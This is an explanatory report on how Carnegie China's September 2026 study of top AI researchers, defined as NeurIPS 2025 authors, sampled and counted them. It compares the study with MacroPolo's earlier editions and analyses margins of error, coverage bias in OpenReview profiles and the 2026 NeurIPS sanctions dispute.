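# How Carnegie China's September 2026 study sampled and counted top AI researchers

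## What the study is and what it reported

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* is a study of where the world's top artificial intelligence (AI) researchers earned their first degrees and where they work now. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang wrote it for Carnegie China, which published it on 23 September 2026. Its best-known finding is that China overtook the United States between 2022 and 2025, as the share of these researchers working in China rose from 27% to about 41% and the share working in the United States fell from 46% to about 34%.

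In this study, a "top AI researcher" is anyone with at least one paper accepted that year at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large annual machine-learning conference. Nobody assessed the researchers individually, and the population excludes engineers who build AI systems at companies but had no NeurIPS paper that year.

Ma and Yang start with the competition between American and Chinese AI models, in which an American lab releases a leading model every few months and a Chinese developer soon follows with one that anyone can download. They see this as "essentially a proxy competition for talent". Because talent can be counted, they ask how the world's elite researchers are divided between countries, by where they studied and where they work, and how that division has changed since 2022.

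### Carnegie China and MacroPolo

Carnegie China is the East Asia-based research center of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington-based think tank. Damien Ma became the center's director in December 2025 and works from Singapore, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025). He previously led MacroPolo, the think tank that created this count and carried it out twice.

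MacroPolo belonged to the Paulson Institute, a Chicago organization that works on US-China relations. Henry M. Paulson Jr., a former US Treasury secretary, founded the institute in 2011. It announced the first count in *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (June 2020). Matt Sheehan, a fellow at MacroPolo, and his co-author Ishan Banerjee had looked up where NeurIPS authors took their undergraduate degrees and went to graduate school, and who employed them. Sheehan concluded that the United States had a huge advantage because it attracted and kept scientists from everywhere, and warned that it would lose this advantage if it began keeping them out.

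That first edition covered the 2019 conference. The second, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered the December 2022 conference and still found the United States well ahead as a place to work. It also found that the Chinese-educated share of the researchers had risen from 29% to 47% in three years. Much of China's rise as a source of researchers therefore happened before the period the Carnegie study covers.

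MacroPolo closed in 2025. It explained in its closing notice that after eight years the Paulson Institute would focus its independent research on supporting its own programs, and that the website would stay up as an archive. Carnegie China then took over the project under the name "AI Talent v3.0". This report calls the three editions 2019, 2022 and 2025, after the conference each one covers.

Ma and Yang write that they kept to the methodology of the earlier editions, but the sampling changed. MacroPolo had drawn a small random sample, while Carnegie China used AI tools to process a far larger group. Ma and Yang also describe the series as the only continuous longitudinal study of elite AI talent over the last six years, though "continuous" is a slight overstatement for three snapshots taken three years apart.

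### NeurIPS and OpenReview

NeurIPS is an annual conference, dating from 1987, where researchers present peer-reviewed papers. The 2025 meeting, held in San Diego and Mexico City, had about 26,400 registrations according to the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet, compared with 1,354 attendees in 2010. In computer science, a paper at a conference of this rank is a finished publication and counts towards a researcher's career much as a journal article does in other fields.

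Researchers submit a manuscript to NeurIPS, and several reviewers score it. An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of submissions, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs look at the disputed cases, and the program chairs settle the final list. The program chairs describe this process in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). They acknowledge that it is noisy at the present scale and that they sometimes accepted papers reviewers disliked and rejected others with high ratings. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year, or 24.5%.

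Ma and Yang give a higher total of 5,823 accepted papers. The extra 533 probably come from two smaller tracks that share the conference's poster sessions, one for datasets and benchmarks and one for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Few of the 533 can be position papers, because NeurIPS (2025) accepted only 40 of those in a pilot year.

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* points out that acceptance to NeurIPS does not depend on attending the conference. This matters for a count that compares China with the United States, because a researcher in Beijing who could not get an American visa in time for San Diego is still a NeurIPS author.

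OpenReview is the website through which authors submit their papers and reviewers assess them. NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community’s Infrastructure* (2025), which announced a $500,000 gift to the site from the conference's foundation in December 2025, describes it as the "backbone of peer review" for NeurIPS and many other leading conferences. OpenReview matters to the Carnegie study because of its personal profiles. In its call for dataset papers, which shared the main track's deadlines, NeurIPS (2025) required every author to have a profile at the time of submission. Authors fill in their own career and education history. According to OpenReview's help page *Entering Institutional Data*, they must list at least one position, with a start date and the institution's name, web domain and country. An author can therefore list only a current job, which may be one reason why Ma and Yang could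 not trace everybody back to a first degree.

### The count and the headline results

The 5,823 papers of 2025 had 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang counted just over 10,000 of them, about 40%, and The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) gives the exact number as 10,280. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that these authors had full career histories on OpenReview, which let Ma and Yang trace them from first degree to current employer, and that Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to process the data and people to check the results. The published percentages for 2025 therefore describe the traced 40%, and apply to the other 15,000 or so authors only if those authors resemble the ones with complete profiles.

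A researcher's *origin* is the country where they earned their undergraduate degree, regardless of citizenship. Their *place of work* is the country of their current institution, which for current students is their university under MacroPolo's 2022 rules. The *retention rate* is the share of researchers from a given country of origin who work there. The one-decimal figures in the table come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

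| Share of top AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Of US origin | – | 13% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China (retention) | 57% | 69% |

The 46% figure for Chinese origin in 2022 follows from Ma and Yang's statement that the share rose 11 points to 57%. MacroPolo had published 47%, but the difference is too small to affect the overall trend.

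On these figures, an American lead of 19.3 percentage points in 2022 became a Chinese lead of 6.4 points in 2025. The remaining share, for the rest of the world, hardly changed, going from 26.5% to 25.2%. China's gain in share is close to the American loss, but the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States very probably rose too, though more slowly than the number in China, because the number of accepted papers more than doubled between the two conferences. The change in shares therefore doesn't imply that large numbers of researchers left the United States for China.

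China's share of the workforce grew because more of the researchers took their first degree there and more of those graduates stayed. Its retention rate is still not especially high. In 2025 China kept 69% of the researchers who took their first degree there, compared with 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe.

The United States also remains the main destination for researchers who move. The share of researchers working there who have a Chinese first degree rose by 4 percentage points after 2022. Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China, with 30 researchers moving from China to the United States for every one who moved the other way. Even with that net loss, more of the researchers in the 2025 data work in China than in any other country.

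Ma and Yang also rank institutions. Peking University took first place from Google, Stan reports that Tsinghua University came second, and South Korea's KAIST climbed twelve places to third. The National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University entered the top 20 at 13th and 16th, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped off the list. India's share of top researchers fell by 2 percentage points, and no Indian institution made the ranking in either year.

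### How others have repeated the figures

The study's percentages have different bases and are easy to mix up. A November headline on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), translates roughly as "nearly 60% of the world's top AI talent took their first degrees in China, 41% ended up staying to work in China". The 41% is a share of all the traced researchers, foreigners included, as the article correctly explains. A reader of the headline could easily take it for the share of China's own graduates who stayed, which is 69%. "Nearly 60%" is the study's 57%, rounded up.

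Summaries of the study also tend to leave out the conference. The National Committee on United States-China Relations, which hosted Ma for a talk in October, introduced the subject in *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) by saying that more than half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. That is a fair summary if one accepts NeurIPS authorship as the test of a top researcher, but the committee did not mention the test in its introduction.

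### The explanations Ma and Yang offer

Ma and Yang give two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers are staying in China: graduates can find jobs more easily in the country's booming AI industry, and tighter visa restrictions make it harder for Chinese researchers, especially graduate students in science and engineering, to come to the United States. This is their interpretation, since the career histories used in the count show where people went but not why.

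Both reasons are plausible. On the first, Ma has said that pay at Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI is now "pretty comparable" with Silicon Valley, The News International reports. The second is less straightforward because the restriction that Ma and Yang cite is a presidential order from mid-2020, more than two years before the 2022 conference. If it helps explain a rise in retention after 2022, its effect must have been delayed. That could well be the case, since a student whom the order kept out of an American doctorate in 2021 might be publishing from a laboratory in Shanghai by 2025.

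Neither reason does much to explain the other change in the table, the rise in Chinese origin from 46% to 57%, since origin depends on where people went to university. A more obvious possible cause is the size of the Chinese university system. 凤凰网, in its report on an article Ma wrote for the Washington Post, gives about 1.7 million Chinese bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, against 500,000 in the United States. Someone who graduated that year and went on to a doctorate would have been well into it by the 2025 conference.

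## Who counts as a top AI researcher

The Carnegie Endowment study counts anyone with at least one accepted NeurIPS paper as a top AI researcher, regardless of their place in the author list, the paper's review scores, or their earlier publications. Each person is counted once, so a professor with ten accepted papers adds as much to the total as a first-year doctoral student with one.

Ma and Yang give three reasons for relying on a single conference, NeurIPS. It allows a like-for-like comparison over time, because MacroPolo used it too. It captures the people they consider most likely to take the technology to new frontiers, whom they call the "Navy Seals" of the field. It also extends an existing data series. Continuity is a good reason for the third edition to stay with NeurIPS, but the series measures the right people only if NeurIPS authors really are an elite.

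MacroPolo made the case at more length in its rules for the 2022 edition. It took no side in the debate over whether countries should build a large workforce of ordinary AI engineers or concentrate on a few elite researchers. It studied the elite because it assumed they are the most likely to make breakthroughs or apply AI to difficult practical problems. It chose NeurIPS because the conference is selective and its papers focus on theoretical advances in neural networks and deep learning, the techniques behind much of the recent progress in AI.

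That focus has since widened. The program chairs of the 2025 conference wrote that people with backgrounds from statistical physics to psychology are joining the field, and that NeurIPS sometimes struggles to find reviewers who know the newer topics. The study's definition of a top AI researcher includes a psychologist who helped write one of these papers.

### Acceptances and citations

Many rankings of AI research select the most cited papers or authors instead. MacroPolo considered this method and decided against it. Survey papers, which summarize a field, get citations because they are easy to cite, and a paper on a very narrow topic can get them because there is nothing else to cite. Groups of researchers can also agree to cite one another, and cultural biases affect whose work gets noticed. Citations also take years to build up, so in September 2026 there would have been little citation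 data for ranking the 2025 papers' authors.

MacroPolo observed that studies based on citations tend to give China a substantially larger share of the world's AI research, particularly when they set a low bar for citations and cover more than 100,000 papers. If that still holds, Ma and Yang found a Chinese lead despite using a measure less favorable to China than citations.

Knowing who wrote a paper could also bias NeurIPS acceptance toward famous laboratories. Reviewing is mostly double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, but MacroPolo notes that senior area chairs and program chairs can see who wrote a paper. In 2025, the datasets and benchmarks track let authors submit under their own names, according to its call for papers.

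### What "top 20%" means

When MacroPolo presented the 2022 results, it called acceptance at NeurIPS a good proxy for about the top 20% of AI research talent. The number evidently comes from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up to the 2019 edition, also describes its "top-tier" researchers by the acceptance rate of about 20%.

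However, an acceptance rate is a percentage of papers, and researchers often have several papers under review at once. Suppose that NeurIPS accepts each paper with a probability of 25%, independently of the others. An author who submits one paper then has a 25% chance of acceptance. An author who submits three has a 58% chance of at least one acceptance, because the probability that all three are rejected is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. With five submissions the chance is 76%, and with ten it is 94%.

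In practice, acceptance decisions are not independent. Some authors are better than others, so acceptances cluster, and the chance that a typical author with three submissions gets at least one accepted is probably somewhat below 58%. But the share of submitting authors with at least one accepted paper is still likely to be well above the acceptance rate. Two laboratories of equal quality can also have different numbers of "top researchers" if one submits more papers per person or lists more authors on each paper. If these habits differ between countries, they could affect the comparison between them.

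A second problem is that the acceptance rate could understate how selective the sample is. It compares accepted papers only with other papers submitted to NeurIPS, and many AI researchers never submit there. If those who do are better than average, accepted authors could be a more select group than the top 20% of the whole field.

How much higher depends on who counts as an AI researcher. The research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), ifeng's report on Ma's Washington Post article. Applying Carnegie's 41% and 34% to all 25,677 NeurIPS 2025 authors would put about 10,500 of them in China and 8,700 in the United States. NeurIPS authors would then be the top fifth of AI researchers in China but more than three fifths in the United States. The U.S. share is hard to believe,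 and Digital Science may well define active researchers in a way that leaves out many NeurIPS authors. Because there is no agreed total from which to calculate a percentile, it is safer to describe these people as authors whose papers passed review at a selective conference.

### A conference four times the size

The number of accepted papers has roughly quadrupled since the first edition, while the acceptance rate has changed little.

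| Conference | Submissions | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,614 | 1,428 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | 25.7% |
| 2025, main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| 2025, total used by Carnegie | – | 5,823 | – |

MacroPolo's methodology page has a misprint in the number of papers accepted for 2022. Its table gives 2,761, but the text below the table gives 2,671. The lower number is right, because 2,671 out of 10,411 submissions is 25.7%, the acceptance rate in the table. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*, a table of submissions and acceptances since 1987, also gives 2,671.

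Ma and Yang acknowledge the growth but hold that NeurIPS authors are still elite. It is difficult to judge whether the standard has slipped. If the number of very good AI researchers also quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, the 2025 authors are as select a group as those of 2019. If it grew more slowly, they are less select. Teams have also been getting larger, which increases the number of authors faster than the number of papers. MacroPolo's samples had 3.9 authors per paper in 2019 and 4.7 in 2022. A study of the best 5,000 researchers in each year would avoid this problem, but it would require a way to rank them.

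The 2025 total also covers more of the conference than the 2022 total did. Since 2021, NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). MacroPolo's 2,671 papers almost certainly exclude that track, because the number matches Paper Copilot's 2022 figure, and Paper Copilot appears to cover only the main track. Its 2024 acceptance rate, for example, is 25.75%, and NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives that year's rates as 25.8% for the main track and 25.3% for the datasets track.

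Subtracting the 40 position papers from the 533 extra papers in Ma and Yang's 2025 total leaves 493. NeurIPS reports that its datasets track received 1,995 submissions, so 493 acceptances would be a rate of 24.7%. That is very close to the main track's 24.5%, and the datasets track's chairs had set out to bring the two rates into line. The extra papers are therefore almost certainly the position papers and the datasets track's accepted papers.

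Including papers from the datasets track probably made little difference to the national percentages, because they are 9% of the total. If China's share among their authors were ten percentage points higher than in the main track, including these papers would raise China's overall share by about 0.9 points, whereas the reported rise since 2022 is more than 13 points. There is also little reason to think these authors are less accomplished, since one of the four best-paper awards in 2025 went to a datasets-track paper, according to the NeurIPS fact sheet.

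### How far reviewers agree

Acceptance is a more reliable test of a top researcher if a different set of reviewers would usually make the same decision. NeurIPS measured how often this happens in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees in the 2021 experiment disagreed about 23% of the 882 papers. Most submissions are rejected, and the committees could agree on many weak papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, so about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had run the process again. If both committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, about three quarters of the list would have changed. The reviewers therefore did a good deal better than chance.

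Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, re-examined the papers from the 2014 experiment and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. They found no correlation between the accepted papers' scores and their citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers that they traced to later publication, higher scores were associated with more impact. They concluded that reviewers could recognize poor papers but were bad at identifying the best ones. On that evidence, NeurIPS acceptance screens out weak research reasonably well but is a poor way to find the few top researchers.

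Both experiments are old, and the conference had fewer than half as many submissions in 2021 as in 2025. The 2025 program chairs give no comparable figure, but they describe several things that probably made decisions noisier. NeurIPS needed over 20,000 reviewers, and many of the area chairs supervising them were first-time volunteers. Because the organizers feared collusion, they relied less on reviewers' own choice of papers and more on automatic matching. Some reviewers apparently raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then criticized the paper in private. The chairs also rejected 11 papers, regardless of their merits, because a co-author had been grossly negligent when reviewing other people's work.

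Inconsistent reviewing is a bigger problem for an individual author than for a count of countries. When reviewers reject one borderline paper and accept another, they change which people count as top researchers, but the national percentages stay about the same as long as the accepted and rejected borderline papers come from much the same mix of countries. Only a bias for or against one country's papers would distort the percentages, and neither experiment measured that.

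### People outside the count and people inside it

The study could not count some of the most important people in AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish much of their work on leading models, so a researcher there may go for years without a conference paper. The engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips running while a model trains seldom write papers. The study also leaves out anyone, including academics, whose 2025 papers appeared only at other machine learning conferences of similar standing, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), or at specialist conferences on computer vision or language.

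The career of the computer scientist Kaiming He is a useful example. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and then worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues wrote the paper on deep residual learning that is the most cited research of this century by Nature's count, ifeng reports. They presented it at a computer vision conference. Under Carnegie's definition, that paper would not have made any of them a top AI researcher in the year it came out. (Kaiming He would have qualified in 2015 through a different paper, on detecting objects in images, which NeurIPS honored ten years later with its Test of Time Award.)

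The definition also includes students, provided they are authors, and counts every co-author equally, however little they did. According to the NeurIPS fact sheet, one of the 2025 best-paper winners had 13 authors and one of the runners-up had three, so the first paper added 13 top researchers to the count and the second added three. Nobody outside the larger team can tell how many of the 13 had the ideas and how many ran a few experiments near the end.

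Counting the people who built a particular AI model can give a very different result from counting NeurIPS authors. The Economist found that 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model released in 2025, had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to ifeng. Carnegie's figure for NeurIPS authors is 57%, even though it counted only first degrees.

Much of this difference comes from location. OpenAI is an American company, whereas most of the Chinese graduates in the Carnegie data work in China, so a better comparison would be with the NeurIPS authors who work in the United States. The share from China also varies by team within American companies. ifeng also reports that a leaked list indicated that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. In addition, a company decides whom to credit on a contributor list and may include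 people who did no research. The 15% is best read as describing one product, and it does not show how many Chinese graduates work on the leading Chinese models.

### The authors of oral papers

MacroPolo also used a much narrower definition of talent. Most papers at NeurIPS are presented on posters, but the organizers choose a few for talks, known as oral presentations. In 2022, they chose 190 papers, with 955 authors. MacroPolo looked up the careers of all 955 and treated them as the "most elite" researchers, roughly the top 2%. Like the top 20%, this is a percentage of submissions, as 190 is 1.8% of the 10,411 papers submitted.

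China did less well by this standard. In 2022 the United States was still "far and away the leading destination" for the most elite group, as MacroPolo put it. Before the first edition of the tracker, MacroPolo (2019) had already estimated from papers at the 2018 conference that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite research but about 25% of the research in a wider upper tier.

None of the six takeaways that Ma and Yang list for 2025 concerns oral presenters, so the list doesn't show whether China has caught up in that group too. China could lead among NeurIPS authors as a whole while the United States still leads among those with the most admired papers.

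Carnegie could have traced the 2025 oral authors, but they would not have been a good match for the 2022 group. The NeurIPS fact sheet lists 87 oral papers for 2025. Paper Copilot lists 77, probably because it leaves out the smaller tracks, which is less than 0.4% of main-track submissions. An oral presentation was therefore about five times as hard to get as in 2022. Adding the 683 "spotlight" papers, which rank between orals and ordinary posters, would bring the group to 3.5% of submissions, about twice MacroPolo's share. The earlier editions had the same problem, since orals made up only 0.5% of submissions in 2019.

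Luck also matters more at this level. In the 2021 experiment, when one committee chose a paper for an oral or spotlight, the other committee did not do so 88.8% of the time. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* concludes that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. With only about 80 oral papers, a few decisions either way could noticeably change a country's share. A fair test of the very top would probably need to use several years of oral papers or include spotlights.

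### The 2026 sanctions dispute

Counting NeurIPS authors is a good way to identify top AI researchers only as long as researchers worldwide want to publish there. In March 2026, the conference nearly lost many of its authors in China.

On 23 March the foundation that runs NeurIPS released a handbook for the 2026 conference that tied submissions to US sanctions law, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers many more organizations than NeurIPS has to exclude. The tool covers dozens of Chinese entities, including large telecom firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

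The China Computer Federation, the country's main association for computing professionals, called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology, a national body for scientists, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). NeurIPS dropped the rule and apologized on 27 March, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law requires.

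None of this affected the 2025 count, because authors had submitted those papers by May 2025 and learned the results in September. It could affect future editions, though. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, reports that the science association had announced that it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and would no longer consider NeurIPS papers in its evaluations. The loss of travel money would have little effect on the data, because authors need not attend. The change to evaluations could matter much more. Researchers in China would have a good reason to submit to ICML or ICLR instead if NeurIPS papers no longer helped them win grants or promotions.

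In April, after the apology, some Chinese scientists were still turning down invitations to help with reviewing, The Wire China reports. However, the organizing committee that NeurIPS lists for its December 2026 conference includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, so the boycott was far from complete. If the tracker stays on its three-year schedule, the next edition will cover 2028, and the dispute may be forgotten by then. But if Chinese researchers did move to other conferences, China's share of top AI researchers would fall in the next count even if none of them had changed jobs.

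## How the authors were sampled in 2019, 2022 and 2025

MacroPolo drew papers at random and looked up everyone who had written them, which gave 675 authors for the 2019 edition and 867 for 2022. Carnegie China counted 10,280 authors for 2025, but they are not a random sample, because Ma and Yang included only those whose career histories they could trace.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
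| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| How authors entered the count | Random draw of papers | Random draw of papers | Full career history on OpenReview |
| Papers drawn | 175 | 186 | – |
| Authors counted | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |
| Share of the conference | 12% of papers | 7% of papers | 40% of authors |

### Random draws of papers

MacroPolo used only some of the accepted papers because finding detailed career information for thousands of people would have taken too much time and money.

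MacroPolo gives two reasons for sampling papers instead of individual authors. The sample reflects the quality of the accepted papers, and it can support estimates about papers as well as people. Sampling papers is also easier, though MacroPolo does not mention this. It requires only the conference program, while sampling authors requires a list of every person, with namesakes told apart and duplicates removed.

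Because MacroPolo chose authors at random before it knew anything about them, an author with no website was as likely to be on the list as one with a detailed online résumé. The researchers still had to find each person's details afterwards, and MacroPolo does not state how often they failed.

For the 955 authors of the 2022 oral papers there was no draw, so MacroPolo could report a margin of error of zero.

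### Where the 7% margin comes from

MacroPolo reports a 7% margin of error for its main samples at a 95% confidence level. If it had repeated the draw many times, about 95 in 100 draws would have given a percentage within 7 points of the true one.

The standard formula for the margin of error on a share near 50%, where the margin is widest, is 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of independent observations. (The 0.98 is 0.5 times 1.96, the number of standard errors on either side of the mean that covers 95% of a normal distribution.) For 186 papers, the margin is 0.98/√186, or 7.2%. Because the sample is a noticeable part of the full list of 2,671 papers, it is slightly more accurate than the formula implies, and correcting for this reduces the margin to 6.9%.

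The same calculation for 2019, with 175 papers out of 1,428, gives a margin of error of 7.4% before the correction and again 6.9% after it. MacroPolo evidently chose its sample sizes to keep the margin within 7%. With the correction, that takes at least 173 papers for 2019 and 183 for 2022, and MacroPolo drew two or three more than that each time.

The margin is therefore calculated from the number of papers, even though the published percentages describe authors. Using the 867 authors instead would give 0.98/√867, or only 3.3%. That would be right if MacroPolo had picked each author independently, but it picked them in groups of co-authors. If a sampled paper is by a Tsinghua professor and three of her doctoral students, all four work in China, and probably most of them took their first degree there. Once a researcher has looked up the professor, the three students add little new information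 about where NeurIPS authors work.

Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, which is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of authors per paper, 4.66 in the 2022 sample, and ρ is the correlation between co-authors on whatever the survey measures. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

- If co-authors were no more alike than strangers, ρ would be 0 and the margin 3.3%.
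- If all the authors of a paper always worked in the same country, ρ would be 1, the factor would be 4.66 and the margin would be 7.2%, the same as for 186 separate observations.
- With ρ at 0.5, the margin would be 5.6%.

Many papers have authors in more than one country, so the true margin of error for a country's share of the 2022 workforce was probably between 3.3% and 7%. MacroPolo's figure is cautious, although a few papers with very long author lists could make it less so. The margin is probably smaller for researchers' country of origin than for where they work, because a single American laboratory may have students from five countries.

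The gap between two countries' shares is less certain than either share, because a sample with too many American papers will tend to have too few Chinese ones, and the two errors add up. For shares of 46.4% and 27.1% in a sample of 186 papers, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points. The American lead of 19.3 points is well outside that margin, but a lead as small as China's in the 2025 data would not have been.

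MacroPolo acknowledges that the margin increases for smaller groups, such as foreign students who graduate in the United States. The increase can be large. About 400 of the 867 authors had a Chinese first degree, so the margin on the share who stayed in China would be between 5 and 11 points, depending on how alike co-authors are. The sample is too small to show much about India. If about 6% of the authors (54 people) took their first degree there, the margin on where they work now is at least 13 points.

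### The 2025 group and its OpenReview profiles

Herald Economy's Korean news report *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026; "Top AI talent chooses China over the United States; South Korea ranks fourth") says the 2025 sample includes only authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories are both known. Of the 10,280 authors counted, 4,174 work in China and 3,514 in the United States.

Stan describes the condition slightly differently, as a full career history from first degree to current employer. A strict reading of the Korean version would exclude people who haven't been to graduate school, such as an undergraduate who helped write a paper or an engineer hired straight after a bachelor's degree, while Stan's version would include them.

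An OpenReview profile lists degrees and jobs together in a section called "Education & Career History". Users have to enter only one current position. NeurIPS uses the list to find conflicts of interest, so that a paper does not go to a reviewer from the author's own university. For the 2025 conference, it checked only the last three years of each person's history.

In its 2026 main-track handbook, NeurIPS lets authors with no earlier publications leave the publications section of their profile empty, as long as they add all their email addresses and affiliations.

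A researcher who finished a first degree in 2012 therefore gains nothing at NeurIPS by entering it. This is probably the main reason so many first degrees are missing, although it is an inference from the rules. A second-year doctoral student, however, may well have finished a bachelor's degree within the three-year window, and has little else to enter so early in a career.

Other conferences ask for more career history. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, tells authors to list all their past and current positions. People use the same OpenReview profile for every conference, so an author who followed CVPR's instructions also has a fuller history when Carnegie looks at NeurIPS. The traced 40% therefore probably over-represent recent graduates and people who submit to several conferences.

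### Sampling error and coverage error

If the 10,280 authors were a random 40% of the total, the formula would give a margin of error of 0.98/√10,280, or just under 1 point. Correcting for the finite total would reduce this to about 0.75. China's lead of 6.4 points would have a margin of about 1.3 points, or perhaps 2 after an allowance for co-authors, so there would be no reasonable doubt that more NeurIPS authors work in China than in the United States.

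A large group also helps with countries that account for a small share of the authors. About 4% of the traced authors took their first degree in India, Herald Economy reports. That is about 410 people, compared with about 54 in MacroPolo's sample. The number for South Korea is close to 590. A retention rate for either country would have meant little in 2022, when a handful of people could move it by several points.

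But these margins measure only sampling error, the luck of a random draw. They leave out coverage error, which arises when the people in the count differ from the people missing from it. The size of that error depends on the share of people missing and on how different they are:

error = share of authors missing × (percentage among traced authors − percentage among missing authors)

If China's share were 5 points lower among the missing authors than among the traced ones, and 60% of authors were missing, the published share would be too high by 0.6 × 5, or 3 points. The number of traced authors doesn't affect this error if the percentage traced stays the same. The error would still be 3 points if the conference were ten times as large and Ma and Yang had traced 102,800 people, or 40% of the total.

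A 3-point error is as large as the typical error of a random sample of about 270 authors, so a modest difference between people who fill in their profiles and people who do not would cancel most of the benefit of the larger group. MacroPolo's sample of 867 had a wide but known margin of error.

### How uneven coverage would have to be

Among the traced authors, 4,174 work in China and 3,514 in the United States, a Chinese lead of 660 people, or 6.4 percentage points. Another 15,397 authors are missing. If 660 more of them work in the United States than in China, the two countries are level. That would take an American lead of about 4.3 points among the missing authors, because there are about one and a half times as many missing authors as traced ones.

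For example, assume that the rest of the world has the same share in both groups.

| Share working in | Traced authors | Missing authors, if the two countries tie | All authors, in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 40.6% | 35.3% | 37.4% |
| United States | 34.2% | 39.5% | 37.4% |
| Rest of the world | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |

In terms of profile completion, the same tie would require full histories for about 43.5% of the authors in China and 36.6% of those in the United States. A seven-point difference in how many people complete their online profiles is plausible. China's first place in 2025 is therefore likely, given the data, but coverage alone could account for it.

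China's rise since 2022 is much harder to attribute to uneven coverage. If its share of all authors had stayed at 27.1%, only about 18% of the missing authors would work there, compared with 41% of the traced ones. Authors in China would then have to be nearly twice as likely as everyone else to have a complete profile. Uneven coverage could account for some of the reported 13.5-point rise, but probably not most of it.

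### Why coverage might differ between countries

Several plausible hypotheses would explain uneven coverage, but they don't all imply a skew in the same direction.

Age is the most obvious factor. If recent graduates list their first degrees more often, the traced group will overrepresent countries whose NeurIPS authors are mostly students and underrepresent those with many mid-career authors, including people who have worked at a company for ten years and list only that job. The United States has many such people at Google, Microsoft and Meta, and China also has them at companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, so the effect on the gap depends on which country's authors are younger on average.

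The ranking of institutions is weak evidence that company researchers were missing from the data. Three companies were in the top ten in 2022, according to Herald Economy, with Google first, Microsoft sixth and Meta seventh. By 2025 Google had fallen to seventh and the other two had left the top ten. Companies publishing less or Chinese universities publishing more could also explain the change. And if Carnegie kept MacroPolo's practice of ranking institutions on all accepted papers, missing profiles would not have affected the ranking at all.

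Differences in research field could also inflate China's share. If authors in China submit to CVPR more often than authors in the United States do, more of them will have received the instruction to list every position.

Some Chinese graduates, however, may have a reason to leave out a degree. A 2020 presidential order that Ma and Yang cite bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States because of their links to particular institutions. An author who wants an American visa might not list a first degree from one of them. This would lower the Chinese-origin share, but probably by very little, since a visa officer can ask for the same information on a form.

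There is some outside evidence that the traced group leans towards China by origin. According to ifeng, The Economist's separate analysis put the Chinese-educated share of 2025 authors at 51%, about six points below Carnegie's figure.

Researchers could test the coverage problem directly for place of work. An author's current institution and its country are among the few required fields in an OpenReview profile, and the papers themselves also list institutions. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) analyzed the institutions of authors on all the accepted papers while the conference was still under way. Ma and Yang, or anyone else with the same data, could compare the countries of the traced authors with those of the missing ones. If the two distributions match, the missing authors have little effect on the headline comparison between China and the United States.

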